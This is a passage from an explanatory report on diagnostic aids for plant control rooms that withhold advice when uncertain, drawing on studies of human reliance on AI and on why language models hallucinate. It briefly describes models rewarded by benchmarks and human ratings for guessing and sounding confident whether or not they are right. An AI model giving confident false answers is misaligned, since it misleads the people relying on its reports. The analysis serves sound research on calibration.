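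The 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest switched in response to 53.3 percent of the AI's advice if it had abstained earlier, compared with 38.2 percent if it had always advised. They also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. The other participants accepted slightly less of the advice after abstentions (68.1 percent, against 73.4), but that difference was not significant.

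Plant operators probably resemble the confident group, so an aid that sometimes stays silent might keep their attention for longer. But the experiment doesn't show whether this would improve safety. Wolczynski and colleagues chose the abstentions at random. The AI's advice was also always sound, so the experiment could not test whether experts who become more willing to accept advice also accept more wrong advice.

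### Choosing which diagnoses to withhold

The break-even formula needs operators' accuracy with and without advice for the particular kind of fault, because an average across all faults can be badly wrong. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, proved a more general version of the rule, in which the best policy shows advice only when doing so reduces the expected loss from people's decisions. If there is a limit on how often the aid may advise, it should advise where the reduction is largest.

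Giacchetta and colleagues trained a model to predict where advice would help. The same person can't make the same decision for the first time both with and without advice, so they used decisions by different people on the same cases. In one dataset, people judging whether emails were fraudulent were right about 79 percent of the time alone and 76 percent when they always saw an AI's answer. A policy learned this way, which could show the answer for at most 30 percent of the emails, reached about 81 percent accuracy.

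A simpler policy of showing the AI's answer for the emails with the highest classifier uncertainty never did better than showing no answers. Uncertainty indicates that a case is hard, but not whether advice will improve the decision. To find out whether it does for a plant, engineers would need trained operators to diagnose the same simulated faults with and without the aid, including faults that the aid gets wrong. Such tests are expensive and would still provide little data on rare faults.

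Designers could instead leave the choice to operators by displaying a diagnosis only on request. Giacchetta and colleagues compared this approach with their learned policy in two experiments with 545 participants in total. People identifying blurred objects were right 80 percent of the time if the policy decided when to show AI suggestions, and 77 percent if they decided for themselves. There was no significant difference with the emails.

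Participants followed the AI's answer for 96 percent of the emails when they had asked for it and for 85 percent when it appeared automatically. One reason may be that people ask for help when they are unsure. In a control room, a wrong diagnosis could therefore be particularly dangerous when the operator has requested it, because they have no firm diagnosis of their own to check it against.

For a threshold to work, the aid's confidence must also be informative when its advice could change a decision. Gor, Sung and Hou (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied teams of people and AI in a question-answering game. When the people and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was hardly better than chance at showing whether it was right. Engineers who test an aid on past faults should therefore look separately at those that operators and the aid diagnosed differently. An average over all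 faults could hide the problem, because it includes many easy ones on which both agree.

### Why language models tend to guess

A language model can write "I don't know", but its developers may have rewarded it for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 10 percent chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

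*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how training on human ratings can also reward a model for sounding sure, whether or not it is right. Developers often train models this way, and raters tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a cautious one.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn zero, but a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

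p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the target, t, so the model does best by answering in that case and abstaining otherwise. A wrong answer loses 9 points with a target of 0.9 and 3 points with a target of 0.75 (the paper gives 2 for the second, which doesn't match its own formula).

The penalty follows the same logic as the break-even rule for operators. With the Berlin threshold of 0.83, a wrong answer should lose about 5 points, because wrong advice lowered those students' accuracy about five times as much as correct advice raised it. A general test can't reflect the damage that errors do in every workplace, so Kalai and colleagues consider it acceptable to set the targets somewhat arbitrarily. A plant's owners know more about the damage errors do there and can set a target that fits.

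The argument proves that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing. It doesn't establish how much less models would guess if developers changed the scoring, because finding that out would require training models under both systems. Wolczynski and colleagues cite several more direct efforts by other researchers to train or prompt language models to decline to answer when they are uncertain.

Telling a model to abstain when unsure is not enough by itself. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model of early 2025 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Newer models may do better, and engineers can check this for their own plant by having a model diagnose past faults at several confidence targets. As the target rises, the model should answer less often and a larger share of its answers should be correct. The engineers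 should also count the correct diagnoses it withholds, because a useless model that always abstains would also make no errors.

### What official design guidance asks for

In the automation chapter of its *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003 edition), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, states that an automated system should "inform the user of automation failure or degradation" and keep users continuously aware of whether it is working. An unexplained empty box would be a poor way to do either. Abstention is part of an aid's normal operation, so its message ("too uncertain", for example) should look different from the one for a breakdown ("aid unavailable"). Operators can then tell whether to expect help with the next fault.

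The standard calls automation with poor feedback "silent" and warns that its behaviour may surprise users. It also warns that "higher trust in automation is not always better", because users may overlook errors. This second warning also applies to diagnoses that an aid still displays after withholding doubtful ones.

A related approach is to change how much work the automation does while people are using it, for example when an operator is overloaded. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed such systems in *Adaptive Automation*, a research letter published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that is explicitly not regulatory guidance. They present the approach as a possible remedy for complacency and fading manual skills, and found that it generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The evidence on whether it helps people notice and recover from automation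 failures was favourable but limited.

An aid that abstains also changes how much work it does, but based on how uncertain its diagnosis is. It may therefore leave the hardest faults to the operator when the operator is busiest. A designer could make the aid respond to workload too, by lowering the confidence threshold for offering a diagnosis when workload is high, but only after testing whether busy operators still check the extra diagnoses.

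The FAA standard requires designers to test automation in its normal and failure modes, and in realistic conditions with representative users, before introducing it. Tests of a diagnostic aid that can abstain should include a wrong diagnosis displayed with high confidence, an announced abstention, a breakdown of the aid, and a fault that sets off no alarm.
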